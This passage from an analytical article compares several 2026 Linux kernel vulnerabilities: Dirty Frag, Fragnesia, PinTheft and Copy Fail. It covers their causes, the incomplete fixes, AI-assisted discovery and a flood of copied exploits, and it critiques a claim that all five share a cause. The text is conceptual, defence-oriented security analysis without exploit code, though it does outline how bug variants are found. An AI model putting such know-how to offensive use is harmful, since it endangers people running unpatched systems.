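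On this reading, Fragnesia resulted from an incomplete fix. Kim's first patch for Dirty Frag was simpler and made ESP copy the data without checking any marker, which would probably have prevented Fragnesia too. The maintainers instead merged Chen's version, which keeps the faster method for packets without shared pages. V12's description of Fragnesia as a "separate bug" is also correct, since the missing lines belong in another function and needed their own patch.

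### More functions that lost the marker

By 21 May, one further patch had resolved four publicly disclosed variants besides Fragnesia, Kim told the mailing list. Kim had posted the first two on 13 May. Sultan Alsawaf of CIQ found the third a day later with Claude Opus 4.6. His colleague Solar Designer quoted him as saying he had worked with his "hands tied", because CIQ did not yet have an exemption from the model's cybersecurity restrictions. V12 published the fourth on 15 May.

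Solar Designer suspected that V12 had based the fourth on Alsawaf's public post, and got no reply when he asked. Kim confirmed that the fix for Alsawaf's variant also blocked V12's exploit. If Solar Designer was right, the closest known bug to V12's was the same one, which Alsawaf had published a day earlier.

These variants are much closer to Fragnesia than Fragnesia is to Copy Fail. A patch note from AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, lists five places in the kernel that moved pages between packets without carrying the marker over, including the one in Fragnesia. Kim's first follow-up patch covered only two of them, but the third version covered all five, after Alsawaf suggested checking more functions. Linux's *ChangeLog 6.1.174* credits Alsawaf and several others, including V12's Aaron Esau, with suggestions for the final patch.

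Once someone has described the first such function, finding the rest mostly means listing every function that moves pages. So Alsawaf's find is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could help with such a search, but weak evidence that it could find a bug without a known one to start from. Kim expects more variants for as long as ESP can decrypt in place.

### PinTheft and the "same path"

Later in May, Esau disclosed PinTheft (CVE-2026-43494), a bug in RDS, another network protocol in the kernel. Among the common distributions, only Arch Linux ships the necessary module by default, so PinTheft affects far fewer computers than the other bugs. Rice describes V12 as an organisation that uses AI agents for its research but does not say what the AI contributed to this discovery.

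Rice concludes that "these five bugs all follow the same path", in which the kernel modifies data in place without checking whether it is changing a shared page of a cached file. The five are Copy Fail, the two Dirty Frag bugs (one of which is Copy Fail 2), Fragnesia and PinTheft.

The statement fits the first four but conflicts with Rice's own description of PinTheft. In his account, a certain sequence of operations makes the kernel lose track of who owns a page, so it can release the page while still holding a pointer to it. If the page later becomes part of the page cache, a write through the old pointer alters a cached file.

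A check for cached pages at the start would not have prevented this, because the page did not yet belong to a cached file. The mistake is that the kernel miscounts the page's owners. PinTheft's cause is closer to that of the ksmbd bugs, in which the kernel also freed something that other code was still using, than to that of Copy Fail. Rice next writes that each bug produced a limited overwrite the kernel didn't mark as dirty. This is true of all five, but it describes their effect, not their cause.

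| Bug | Public in 2026 | Finder | Role of AI | Stated relation | Shared cause | Shared effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 29 April | Lee and colleagues at Theori | scanned the code, guided by Lee's hypothesis | same family as Dirty Pipe | not with Dirty Pipe | yes |
| Dirty Frag, ESP bug | 7 May | Kim; Chen independently | unclear | motivated by Copy Fail, same sink | with Copy Fail in general terms, and the same sink | yes |
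| Dirty Frag, RxRPC bug | 7 May | Kim | unclear | same class as Copy Fail | with Copy Fail in general terms | yes |
| Copy Fail 2 | 7 May | SiCk, from the public fix | none stated | n-day | identical to the ESP bug | yes |
| Fragnesia | 13 May | Bowling | AI auditing tool helped | separate bug in the Dirty Frag class; "activated" by its patch | with the ESP bug, through an incomplete fix | yes |
| PinTheft | later in May | Esau | not specified | "same path" as the others, according to Rice | no | yes |

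Because these bugs all have the same effect, an administrator who closes any of them should then make the kernel reload its cached files from disk, in case someone has already altered the cached copies. Preventing an attack, however, depends on the bug's cause and the component it affects. Disabling the module behind Copy Fail did nothing against Dirty Frag, while disabling the ESP modules also stopped Fragnesia. PinTheft required attention to RDS. An administrator who took "the same path" literally might have expected one fix to cover all of the bugs.

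### Hundreds of copies

Copy Fail also led to many exploits that added little. Rice reports that people published more than 300 GitHub projects that they claimed contained new implementations. Of the exploits VulnCheck reviewed, over 85% were plain copies or "AI-enhanced" versions whose main addition was coloured text. Fewer than 15% contained a real improvement, such as support for older versions of Python or a translation into another programming language.

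These figures cover programs that exploit one known bug, so they don't measure how many newly reported bugs are copies of older ones. Rice blurs this distinction at the end of the guide by describing the 85% as a share of published exploits in general. VulnCheck also found at least one exploit that looked like a copy because it was labeled as a Fragnesia exploit, but used a new, unpatched bug. This became clear only when the code was examined.

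Later searches have made such checks harder to do by hand. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had found and exploited 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel, at about $1,280 each. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a third of them were already under public discussion. "Distinct" means only that the flaws differ from one another, so some may still be as close to a known bug as Alsawaf's variant was to Fragnesia.
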